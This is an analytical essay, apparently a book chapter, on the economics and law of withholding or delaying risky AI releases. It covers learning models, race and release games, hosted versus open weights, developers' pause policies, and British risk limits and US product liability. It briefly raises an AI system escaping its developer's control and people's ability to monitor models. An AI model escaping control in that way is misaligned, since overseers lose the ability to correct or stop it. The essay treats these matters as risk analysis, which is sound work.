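The choice so far has been all or nothing. When people can choose how much of something to use, expecting to learn more doesn't always call for caution. The economist Larry Epstein gave a general test for when it does in 1980. *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) applies that test to a product that may turn out to be toxic. People choose how much to consume now, learn something about the harm, and then choose again.

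Better information spreads out the beliefs that people will eventually hold. Without research, they might still put the chance of harm at 50% next year, whereas conclusive research would move them to 0% or 100%. Epstein's test treats the effect of one more unit of consumption today on expected future welfare as a function of those beliefs. If the function is concave, spreading out the beliefs lowers its average, so people should consume less now. If it is convex, they should consume more.

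The test is hard to apply when harm accumulates. Gollier and colleagues therefore studied a specific case, in which total damage is proportional to later consumption plus whatever part of earlier consumption is still toxic. Two effects pull in opposite directions. People who expect to learn can postpone sacrifices until they know whether they need them. But their future exposure will then depend on the news, which makes the future riskier, and cautious people prepare for that by consuming less today. With v as the utility function for the later period, caution wins only if

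−v‴/v″ > 2 × (−v″/v′).

The left side is prudence, which measures how strongly people save when their future becomes riskier. The fraction on the right is absolute risk aversion, which measures how much they dislike risk. For the utility functions in Jones's model of growth and extinction, the condition holds only if γ is below 1. Jones uses values of 2 and 3, at which the prospect of learning justifies using more of the product now.

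This surprising result is relevant to AI services whose harm builds up gradually with use, such as a slow loss of skills among the people who rely on them. Those people can make up for heavy early use by cutting back later. A developer who publishes a model that helps someone start an epidemic has no such remedy, so the argument for waiting in the running example still holds.

### Gradual adoption

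*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) examines how fast a whole economy should adopt a technology that may prove disastrous. In its model, the new technology improves faster than the old one, and each sector decides when to switch. If a disaster occurs, some sectors can't switch back and suffer damage from then on. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming.

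In the simplest version, where both technologies suit every sector equally well, a sector should switch when

Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)].

Q_N and Q_O are the sector's output with the new and old technologies, g_N and g_O are their growth rates, and ρ is the rate at which people discount the future. The left side is the immediate gain from switching. On the right, μ is the current probability that the new technology is disastrous, λ is the yearly rate at which a disaster would arrive if it is, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. The bracket is the total loss to a sector that can't switch back, where δ is the yearly damage as a multiple of the new technology's output.

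Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% probability of disaster and a 50% chance of being unable to switch back to the old technology. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Damage ranges from one to five times output. After 20 years without a disaster, its probability has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. If the new technology grows by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, their formula implies that only about 3% of sectors should have switched to the new technology after 20 years, but nearly 80% after 40.

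If the new technology grows by 3.8% a year instead, full adoption should take almost 60 years, up from about 40. Faster growth makes the technology more attractive, but it also makes the damage grow faster. At a discount rate of 4%, a permanent loss that grows by 2.6% a year has a present value of about 71 times its first-year size, and one that grows by 3.8% has a present value of 500 times. When damage is small compared with output, though, faster growth justifies faster adoption.

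These numbers are not forecasts, since the 60-year figure depends heavily on a growth rate just below the discount rate, and adoption is slow partly because the new technology starts out no better than the old one. The model also assumes that people learn equally fast no matter how few sectors have switched. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use may teach people about the risks, which could justify experiments in a few sectors.

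Sectors where a disaster would do the least damage should adopt AI first, regardless of the exact numbers. Companies that bear only part of the damage will adopt it too early and may do so in the wrong order. A regulator can therefore improve matters by imposing a waiting period that bars the most dangerous uses until the risk has fallen.

### The cost of delay

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that waiting is much more costly than people who call for a pause assume. About 170,000 people die every day, and AI far more capable than humans might cure most of what kills them. Bostrom compares launching it to risky surgery for a fatal disease. If people now have an average of 40 years left and would have 1,400 after a successful launch, launching increases their life expectancy as long as

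(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

where x is the chance that the launch kills everyone. That holds for any x below about 97%.

This compares launching now with never launching. If safety research reduces the risk over time, people alive today should wait until another year of research would lower the risk by less than the delay costs them in deaths from other causes. With a yearly death rate of 2.5%, Bostrom's formula gives these delays:

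| Yearly reduction in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now |
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

The yearly reductions are relative, so a 10% reduction lowers a 20% risk to 18%. Discounting future years of life by 3% a year lengthens many of the delays. It also changes the answer to "never" when the initial risk is 50% and research makes no progress.

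Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after such a system exists, when researchers can study it directly. In his more detailed models, the best plan is therefore often to develop it quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. This is temporary withholding, for the same reason as in the running example. When he adds safety tests that sometimes reveal danger, the best plan is to launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. The tests improved the expected outcome in all eight of his scenarios, though by less than 4%, partly because he assumed they were infrequent and insensitive.

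The calculation counts only people who are already alive, which is its main weakness as an argument for haste. Bostrom adopts this perspective deliberately and leaves future generations for later work. He notes that his earlier research found that even very long delays could be best if they reduced the risk of extinction and future people counted too. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

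Counting future generations doesn't automatically favour a long wait, because humanity faces other dangers in the meantime. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighed those dangers against the risk of launching AGI and was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

The harm from delay also depends on the alternatives. Bostrom says that if people became confident that other medicine would soon slow ageing by 90%, waiting 50 years for safer AI might make sense. As with the benefits in Jones's model, a developer who delays one system should count only the deaths that this system would prevent but existing systems or a safer version would not.

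Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong, including one in which people postpone the launch each time the date arrives. The developer in the running example gets 57 only by releasing the system when the news is good. A developer who always finds another reason to wait gets 0, which is worse than the 21 from releasing now.

### Which releases can be undone

How much a developer gains by waiting depends on whether it can withdraw the system later. With a hosted model, users send requests to machines that the developer controls. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists what the developer can do if such a model turns out to be dangerous: block users, limit how often they use it, remove features, prohibit some applications or shut it down. The paper excludes open models, for which these restrictions are "largely unenforceable". *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to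 manage frontier AI risks* (2024) repeats the list and adds that developers need continuous monitoring and thresholds for deciding when to act.

Suppose the developer in the running example offers the system as a hosted service now, learns the true risk after a tenth of its service life, and shuts it down if the risk is 0.005. If benefits and risks are spread evenly over the service life, this plan is worth

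0.95 × 70 + 0.05 × 0.1 × (−910) ≈ 62.

That is slightly better than the 57 from waiting. Publishing the weights now is still worth only 21, because nobody can recall the copies. The developer should start the hosted service and keep the weights private at least until the risk is clear. Hosting is no better than waiting if the developer needs more than about a fifth of the service life to learn how large the risk is.

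Shutting down a hosted model prevents only future harm. It doesn't erase weapon instructions that a user has already saved, and it doesn't stop someone who has stolen the weights from running the model. A fast enough catastrophe could also be over before anyone reacts. Releasing a model in stages, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019, gives a developer time to learn between stages, but the developer can't take back weights it has already published.

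Hosted models also become harder to withdraw as people start to depend on them. O'Brien and colleagues note that Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many users had built anything on them. Shutting down a model that hospitals or power companies rely on could lead to deaths. In the running example, waiting again becomes better than hosting if users' losses from a shutdown would exceed about 99, which is more than the system's entire benefit. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers arrange substitutes for critical users in advance and state in contracts that they may restrict or withdraw the model.

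New discoveries can also make a model more dangerous after its release. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of outside tools and new ways of turning a model into an agent, which can extend its abilities long after its developer has tested it. The developer of a hosted model can then cut off those tools or limit use. Before publishing weights, a developer has to judge what the model could do with tools that don't exist yet.

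## When other developers may release anyway

A developer who withholds a system removes the danger of that one release, but total risk also depends on what other developers do. If a rival soon releases something just as dangerous, the first developer may have given up the benefit and gained only a delay. Anthropic used this argument in 2026 to explain why it would not promise to pause alone. The argument is sometimes right, but it depends on predictions about rivals, and a company with a product to sell has an incentive to predict that rivals will release anyway.

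### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds, given what others have released or will release. It equals the chance of catastrophe if the developer releases the system minus the chance if the developer doesn't.

In the harsher version of the running example, the redesigned system leaves a 0.001 chance of catastrophe and, judged alone, is worth −110. Now suppose a rival is releasing a comparable system with the same risk. If the catastrophe would come from a malicious user who needs only one capable model, a second model gives that person little extra help. If it raises the total chance from 0.001 to 0.0012, the marginal risk is 0.0002 and the release is worth 90 − 40 = 50, so the calculation now favors release.

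That reversal depends on how much the two risks overlap. If the danger is that a system escapes its developer's control, each release adds its own chance of disaster. Two independent risks of 0.001 combine to almost 0.002, so the rival's release does not justify a second one.

A developer who counts only the marginal risk of a release must also count only its marginal benefit. If the rival's system already supplies 80 of the 90 units of benefit, the second release adds 10 units of benefit and a marginal risk of 40, so its net value is 10 − 40 = −30.

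To justify releasing, the developer also has to be fairly sure that the rival will release, not just have a vague sense that somebody eventually will. If the rival releases with probability r, the developer's own release is worth 50r − 110(1 − r), which is positive only when r is above 0.69.

The argument leads to a bad outcome when everyone uses it. Suppose two developers, each with its own users, both expect the other to release. Each calculates that its own release adds 50, so both release. Together they produce benefits of 180 and an expected loss of 240, for a total of −60. If both had withheld, the total would have been 0. Both did the arithmetic correctly, but each was right that the other would release only because the other was reasoning the same way.

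### A release game for two developers

These sums count harm to everyone, but a company bears only part of the harm it causes. Suppose a developer who releases alone gains 90, and two who both release split the market and gain 45 each. Each release adds an expected loss of 200 to the world, with no overlap, and each developer bears a share s of the total loss, whoever caused it. One developer's payoffs are then:

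| | The other releases | The other withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 45 − 400s | 90 − 200s |
| Withhold | −200s | 0 |

If the other developer releases, releasing is better when 45 > 200s, or s < 0.225. If the other withholds, releasing is better when 90 > 200s, or s < 0.45. When s is below 0.225, releasing is therefore better whatever the other developer does, which makes it a dominant strategy. But if both release, each gets 45 − 400s, which is negative when s is above 0.1125.

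| Share of the loss, s | What the developers do | How it compares with both withholding |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1125 | Both release | Both developers prefer it |
| 0.1125 to 0.225 | Both release | Both developers are worse off |
| 0.225 to 0.45 | One releases and the other withholds | The one that releases gains and the other loses |
| Above 0.45 | Both withhold | The same |

If the only benefits of release are the developers' gains, the best outcome for the world is for both to withhold, whatever the value of s. If only one withholds, that still helps, because it cuts the expected loss from 400 to 200. But the cautious developer loses the market to its rival.

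At s = 0.2, both developers lose 35 by releasing and would agree to withhold. But if one keeps the agreement, the other can get 50 by breaking it. The expected penalty for cheating therefore has to exceed 50. If inspectors catch only half of the cheats, the penalty has to exceed 100.

A law that made each developer bear more than 45% of the loss would stop both releases without any agreement. Liability can do this for ordinary harm, but limited liability weakens it for catastrophes, because shareholders can lose no more than they invested. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* makes this point about Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares at a valuation near $2 trillion. A company worth that much could pay for at most 2% of a $100 trillion disaster. If the two developers in the game each bore only 2% of the loss, they wouldn't want an agreement.

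If the risks overlap, so that the second release adds an expected loss of only 40, a developer gains by following a rival's release at every share s up to 1. When s is above 0.45, neither developer wants to release first, but each would follow the other. Each will then hold back without a penalty if it is confident that the other is holding back too.

### Racing with less care

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) treats caution as a matter of degree. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and only the winner's system matters. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its system avoids disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e measures enmity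 between teams. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader's safety level is σ, the follower can overtake by choosing a level just below σ − Δ. That is worth doing if σ − Δ > (1 − e)σ, so the leader stays ahead only if its own level is no higher than

σ = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1.

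With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.25, the safety level rises to 0.8. A leader can be careful if it is far ahead or if its rivals don't much mind who wins.

Unlike in the release game, restraint can backfire here when the leader has more than one rival. If the leader drops out of a two-team race, the remaining team has nobody to beat and can be as careful as it likes. But if a third team is only 0.05 behind the second, the leader's withdrawal at full enmity cuts the winner's safety level from 0.2 to 0.05. So the claim that a cautious company must stay in the race depends on how close its rivals are to each other, as well as to the company.

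In the model, the race becomes more dangerous as more teams join. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and enmity is at its maximum, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams each choose 0.2. More surprisingly, letting teams see each other's capabilities also increases the danger. With two teams, the average safety level falls from 0.5 to a third, which is also the average lead, because teams that know they are close reduce safety. However, the model leaves out agreements between developers, who can hardly agree on limits without knowing what the others have built.

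### The unilateralist's curse

A developer can release a dangerous system even without pressure from competitors. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers people who all want what is best for the world, but who decide separately whether to take a step that any one of them can take alone. Whether the step is taken then depends on the judgment of whoever is most optimistic about it.

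Suppose five developers each have a system that is too dangerous to release, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them releases it is

1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41, or 41%.

Suppose five developers could each release a dangerous system, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one releases it is 41%. If they all rely on the same misleading test, the chance is closer to 10%. Requiring three of the five to agree before any release would cut it to 0.9% when errors are independent. Giving every developer a veto would make a dangerous release rarer still, but if each also had an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a safe system dangerous, they would block 41% of safe systems.

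A developer who is alone in wanting to release a system should take that as evidence that it is dangerous. Suppose half of such systems are dangerous, and each developer judges correctly 90% of the time. A developer who has judged a system safe should put the chance of danger at 10%. If four others have independently judged it dangerous, that chance rises to 99.9%. The fact that rivals haven't released a similar system is much weaker evidence, since they may not have built one yet.

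A developer who has correctly seen the danger can also be tempted to release anyway because of the curse, reasoning that somebody else will. In this example, the chance that at least one of the other four makes the mistake is 34%, about half of the 69% needed in the earlier calculation.

### Anthropic's lead clause

Anthropic built the argument about rivals into its safety policy in February 2026. Earlier versions had committed the company to keeping the absolute risk from its own models acceptable, whatever others did. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced that commitment with separate lists of what the company would do alone and what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic justified the change by arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company said this had not happened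 yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

In an appendix, Anthropic makes pausing depend on its lead over competitors. If it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead. "Highly capable" means roughly that the model could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams. Anthropic also promises to delay if every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety and Anthropic can't yet make an equally strong case.

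Neither promise covers a close rival with weak safeguards, which is when the pressure to release is greatest. The race model predicts this gap, since a leader in that model can be only as careful as its lead allows. The lead clause may also seldom apply. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile blog post, reports an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective in July, keeps the clause and adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases, but doesn't commit it to doing so.

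Anthropic's old promise to pause was weaker than it looked. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the first version of the policy, in 2023, already let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless rival. The second version extended this exception to any rival about to pass one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily have thought Anthropic had committed to pausing even if its rivals didn't, and that the company was responsible for that impression.

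Williams and Freund expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own promises. On balance, they still prefer it to a promise that Anthropic wouldn't keep. They argue that the old escape clause would have given the company an incentive to claim that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. That incentive remains, but the new policy requires the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to oversee the company's mission, to approve any risk report that relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead. This makes particular people answerable for the claim, though none of them is as independent of Anthropic as a regulator would be.

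### Shared limits without an enforcer

If no developer wants to hold back alone, they could agree to do it together. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on common limits and not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches "a certain concrete milestone", according to The Standard's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*. He thought AI could produce fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, and that monitoring might not improve as quickly.

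The limits would rest partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). If the model gives the N tokens that actually come next probabilities of p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ).

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better predictions.

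On November 30, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, extended the idea to limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that developers would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman argued that shared standards would keep cautious companies from falling behind. *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (NDTV Profit, 2026) reports that OpenAI was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards, and that the company said its September pause had come at a "real competitive cost".

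This is the reasoning of the release game, and a developer that follows it can call for limits while continuing to release models. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a *Washington Post* report that OpenAI and Anthropic had kept releasing advanced models despite public calls to slow down. When s is between 0.1125 and 0.225, a developer sincerely wants both developers to withhold but still does better by releasing.

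For the same reason, a limit needs a number and somebody to enforce it, and the proposals have neither. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* notes that Pachocki didn't name a first limit or a starting date. Constantin finds that Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI had been more specific about enforcement three years earlier, when its *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested an agreed yearly limit on the growth of AI capability, backed by an international authority that could inspect systems and restrict their deployment.

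Perplexity is also a doubtful basis for a limit. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) points out that skill at predicting text doesn't reflect every kind of risky behaviour. Further training or new tools can make a model more dangerous without improving its predictions. Scores also depend on the test text and on how each company divides text into tokens, so developers would need a common test to compare results. Still, a rough measure may be more useful for an agreement than a better one if rivals can check only the rough one.

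### Legislation and a waiting period

The same day, Amodei (2026) called for binding rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which sets out five principles for US legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier. Under these rules, the government could block both the release and the internal use of models that pose an unacceptable risk, so the developer would no longer be the only one who could impose full withholding.

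Under the speed limit, a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of later ones. A qualified agency could extend the wait. This would give people time to study a model before it helps build its successor. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version for itself, along with a delay to its next model.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports the waiting period but calculates that it would gain little time. He projects that a 60 to 90-day rule starting in January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day version would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively, if Anthropic kept it up throughout. These are medians from a forecasting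 model with very wide ranges, and he generously assumes that the 60 to 90-day rule would apply to every small improvement in an AI model.

Lifland's larger objection is that Amodei relies on domestic action. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the US lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the US is serious, and then negotiate. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, though his earlier essay called for coordination with China. If the US lead is six to twelve months, the US could delay for about two months without losing it, but not for several years. Lifland and Amodei therefore disagree mainly about how much time safety research needs. Others would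 go further than either. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

Critics from the opposite side fear that binding rules would protect the companies that helped write them. In Freedom Bunker's paraphrase, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, told his followers that rules for laboratories with large legal teams would let incumbents "close the club behind them". He also objected that Amodei had a plan for aligning AI but not for aligning the officials who would control it. In the release game, a rule that keeps out new competitors raises incumbents' profits whether or not it improves safety, so their support is poor evidence that it does.

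The severity of this problem depends on how legislators write the rules. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, a September newsletter from amuse on X about an earlier bill, the FRONTIER Act, concedes that the bill's heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in recent AI spending. Its greater concern is a shortage of licensed assessors. If only three firms could do the work and each appointment took nine months, a growing company might run out of money while it waited. The bill would have Congress's auditors check the assessor market for such bottlenecks every year.

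## Tests in engineering and law for products that may not be sold

Legislators who want to keep some AI systems off the market have to specify which ones. Regulators of dangerous industries and courts that hear injury claims have long faced the same problem. Safety regulators often set a limit on risk, and an activity that exceeds it must change or stop. American product law usually compares a product's design with a safer alternative, so a dangerous product that nobody can make safer tends to stay on sale. AI rules have borrowed from both traditions, but few address a system that is nearly always beneficial and very occasionally disastrous.

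### The British tolerability limits

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates risks from work in Britain, sorts them into three regions in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001). Risks in the top region are unacceptable whatever the benefits. HSE would rule out an activity there unless it can be changed enough to move into a lower region, or there are exceptional reasons to keep it. Risks in the bottom region are "broadly acceptable", and HSE doesn't usually ask for more precautions. In the middle region, people tolerate a risk for the activity's benefits, provided the operator keeps the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

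HSE puts the top of the tolerable region at a yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000 for a worker and 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public. The bottom is 1 in a million for both. For a single industrial site, HSE considers the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. It took that figure from the risk that ministers had judged just tolerable at Canvey Island, a cluster of industrial installations on the Thames. HSE calls all these numbers guidelines and says the individual limits "rarely bite", since most industries do much better.

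Within the tolerable region, an operator must adopt a further safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the harm it would prevent. HSE's now-withdrawn manual for inspectors of major chemical sites, *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, expresses this as a ratio of cost to benefit. An operator can refuse a measure only if the ratio exceeds a limit that is at least 1 and rises as the risk approaches the intolerable region. The manual mentions 10 as a suggested maximum for this limit.

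In the running example, the redesign is clearly required because it gives up 10 in benefit to avoid an expected loss of 180. The redesigned system still has an expected loss of 20. Inspectors don't apply the test to withholding as if it were one more safety measure. If they did, withholding would give up 90 in benefit to avoid an expected loss of 20, a ratio of 4.5. With the limit on that ratio set at 10, the developer would have to withhold a system with a net benefit of 70. The manual is based on the assumption that operators can nearly always do something more without shutting the plant down. ALARP therefore governs how an activity goes ahead, and only the upper limit on risk can stop it.

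HSE also considers a ban when it can't find any control measure that people could trust to work in practice, or when nothing will allay society's concerns. Its examples are pottery glaze containing raw lead and 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen that turns directly from a solid into a vapour, which makes exposure very hard to control. Manufacturers had alternatives to both, so Perrow would have judged them easy to give up. HSE says such bans are rare because technology can now control most risks.

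### Curves that plot frequency against deaths

A limit on individual risk doesn't distinguish between a thousand separate deaths and one accident that kills a thousand people. Engineers therefore draw an FN curve, which shows how often accidents kill at least N people. The regulator adds a limit line, and a site's curve should stay below it. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of a university textbook, gives the general form:

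F(N) ≤ C/N^α.

F(N) is the yearly frequency of accidents with N or more deaths, C is the highest frequency allowed for accidents with at least one death, and α is the steepness of the limit line. At α = 1, accidents ten times as deadly must be ten times as rare, which TU Delft calls risk neutral. At α = 2, they must be a hundred times as rare, so the limit is stricter for one large accident than for many small ones with the same total number of deaths.

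The Dutch line for industrial sites has C = 0.001 and α = 2. HSE published only the point for 50 deaths, but its inspectors extended it into a line with α = 1, which implies C = 0.01.

| Deaths in one accident | Highest yearly frequency, British line | Highest yearly frequency, Dutch line |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a billion |
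| 1 million or more | 1 in 100 million | 1 in a quadrillion |

These lines have the same form as the Pareto law, with α as the exponent in both. If a site's accidents lay exactly on the British line, each tenfold range of accident size, such as 10 to 100 deaths, would add about 0.023 expected deaths a year, and the total would grow without limit unless something capped the size of an accident. On the Dutch line the total could never exceed 0.0016, and nearly nine tenths of it would come from accidents that kill fewer than ten people. A technology with a tail exponent of 0.7, typical of the estimates for cyber losses, crosses both lines at large enough losses unless its losses have a cap.

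Regulators disagree about whether large accidents deserve the extra penalty. HSE's inspectors moved towards using the expected number of deaths after research that, according to HSE, questioned explicit aversion to scale. The Dutch are inconsistent, as *How safe is safe enough?* points out, because they count deaths linearly in cost-benefit analyses for flood defences but not in industrial limits.

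*FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023) returns to the argument that limit lines lead to inconsistent judgements, whatever their slope. For example, a plant might have only one kind of accident, which kills 50 people once in 4,000 years. It fails the British test with 0.0125 expected deaths a year. A second plant, whose accident frequencies lie exactly on the limit line from one death up to 1,000, passes with 0.075 expected deaths a year, six times as many.

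A limit for each site also has to reflect how many sites there are. Dutch engineers derived their site limit from a limit for the whole country. In the formula TU Delft gives, C is inversely proportional to the number of sites and equals 0.001 when there are 1,000 of them. An AI regulator would have to decide how many developers share a national limit before telling any one of them what it may release.

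Exceeding the limit doesn't automatically close a plant. HSE estimated the risks around about 1,400 major hazard sites and found that about 50 sites exceeded its limit for accidents harming 50 or more people. According to the inspectors' manual, HSE did not enforce reductions in purely societal risks, but asked operators to take affordable measures voluntarily.

### A limit on a risk that nobody can measure

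Suppose the redesigned system in the running example has a service life of one year, so that its residual risk is 1 in 10,000 a year. The British line permits this risk if the catastrophe would kill no more than 100 people, and the Dutch line permits it if the catastrophe would kill no more than three. Neither line takes the system's benefit of 90 into account.

For the worst outcomes, the limits contradict each other. If an AI catastrophe would kill everyone, each person's risk of dying in it equals the chance that it happens. A chance of 1 in 10,000 a year would just meet HSE's individual limit for the public. The British line, extended to 8 billion deaths, would allow only about 1 in 800 billion a year. A regulator who copied one of these limits for AI would therefore have to choose between standards that differ by a factor of 80 million. HSE never meant its numbers for this purpose, and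 it warns that the 50-death limit applies directly only to major industrial sites and may not suit even a burst dam.

The larger difficulty is that the developer has no reliable frequency to plot. The less certain a likelihood is, the more weight HSE's assessors give to the consequences, and in the extreme case they assume that the event will happen. If this were applied to every imaginable catastrophe, almost any powerful AI system would be unacceptable. HSE avoids that result by expecting employers to consider only reasonably foreseeable causes of harm. Someone still has to judge which AI catastrophes are foreseeable, much as Gardiner's precautionary principle requires a judgement about which outcomes are realistic.

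HSE's condition for a ban is more useful here than its numbers because a developer can apply it without estimating frequency. The developer can ask whether there is any control that people could trust to work in practice. There is none for the biological design model with published weights, but there may be one for a hosted version with a few vetted users. However, HSE's bans don't show how to treat an uncontrollable product that people badly need, because the products it banned had good substitutes.

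### The alternative-design test

American courts usually consider a product after it has hurt somebody. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) is a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. It isn't binding, and some states use other tests, but it has been influential. Under section 2(b), a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and the product is not reasonably safe without it.

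The system in the running example would be defective if its developer released it unchanged, because the redesign prevents far more harm than it costs. The redesigned system would not be defective if nobody could design a better one, even in the harsher version, where it is worth −110. Section 2(b) compares the first two columns of the table and leaves out the third, in which the developer withholds the system.

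Judging a product against a safer design has practical advantages. An injured person can have an engineer present such a design in court, and the jury can compare it with the product. Juries would find it much harder to estimate what society would lose without the product.

Negligence law, under which liability depends on whether someone took reasonable care, has a similar focus. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) describe a 1932 case in which a court faulted a tugboat for having no working radio receiver, even though going without one was common practice. A receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost. They conclude that voluntary AI standards may already carry legal weight, because a developer can't defend itself just by showing that its competitors were equally careless. This pressures developers to add safeguards. But the case concerned a missing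 safeguard, and a developer whose system has every known safeguard could argue that it took reasonable care.

### Products condemned as a whole

The *Restatement* allows one exception, in comment e to section 2. Some courts have suggested that a design can be so "manifestly unreasonable" that the maker should be liable even though no reasonable alternative exists. The product must be very dangerous and have very little social value.

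The comment's main example is a toy gun that fires hard pellets fast enough to injure children. If water pistols and guns with soft pellets count as alternatives, the ordinary test is enough. But if buyers want the realism of hard pellets, no safer design can replace the toy, because the feature they value is the one that injures. A court could still condemn the toy on the ground that no reasonable person who knew the facts would let a child use it.

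Many AI systems raise the same problem of definition. A version without knowledge of dangerous viruses may be a reasonable alternative to "a model that helps biologists", but "a model that helps biologists study dangerous viruses" may have no reasonable alternative. The court's description of the product can therefore determine whether the developer should have redesigned it.

Courts rarely use the exception, partly because few products have so little value. They also tend to think that legislatures are better placed to ban whole categories, such as alcohol or firearms, than a jury hearing about one injury. Some courts have gone further. New Jersey's supreme court held in *O'Brien v. Muskin* (1983) that a jury could find an above-ground swimming pool defective without proof of a safer design. Maryland's highest court made the makers of certain cheap handguns liable in *Kelley v. R.G. Industries*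 (1985), and Louisiana's ruled similarly on asbestos in *Halphen v. Johns-Manville* (1986). Legislators narrowed or overturned all three rulings within five years. Maryland replaced its court's rule with a board that decides which handguns dealers may sell, so products could still be withheld, but by a regulator instead of a court.

The exception is also poorly suited to tail risk, because it covers only products with negligible social value. It could apply to an AI tool that has hardly any use except to write malicious software, but not to a medical system that helps millions of patients and has a small chance of causing an epidemic. It also would not apply to the redesigned system in the harsher version of the example. That system's expected harm is more than twice its benefit, but a benefit of 90 is still substantial.

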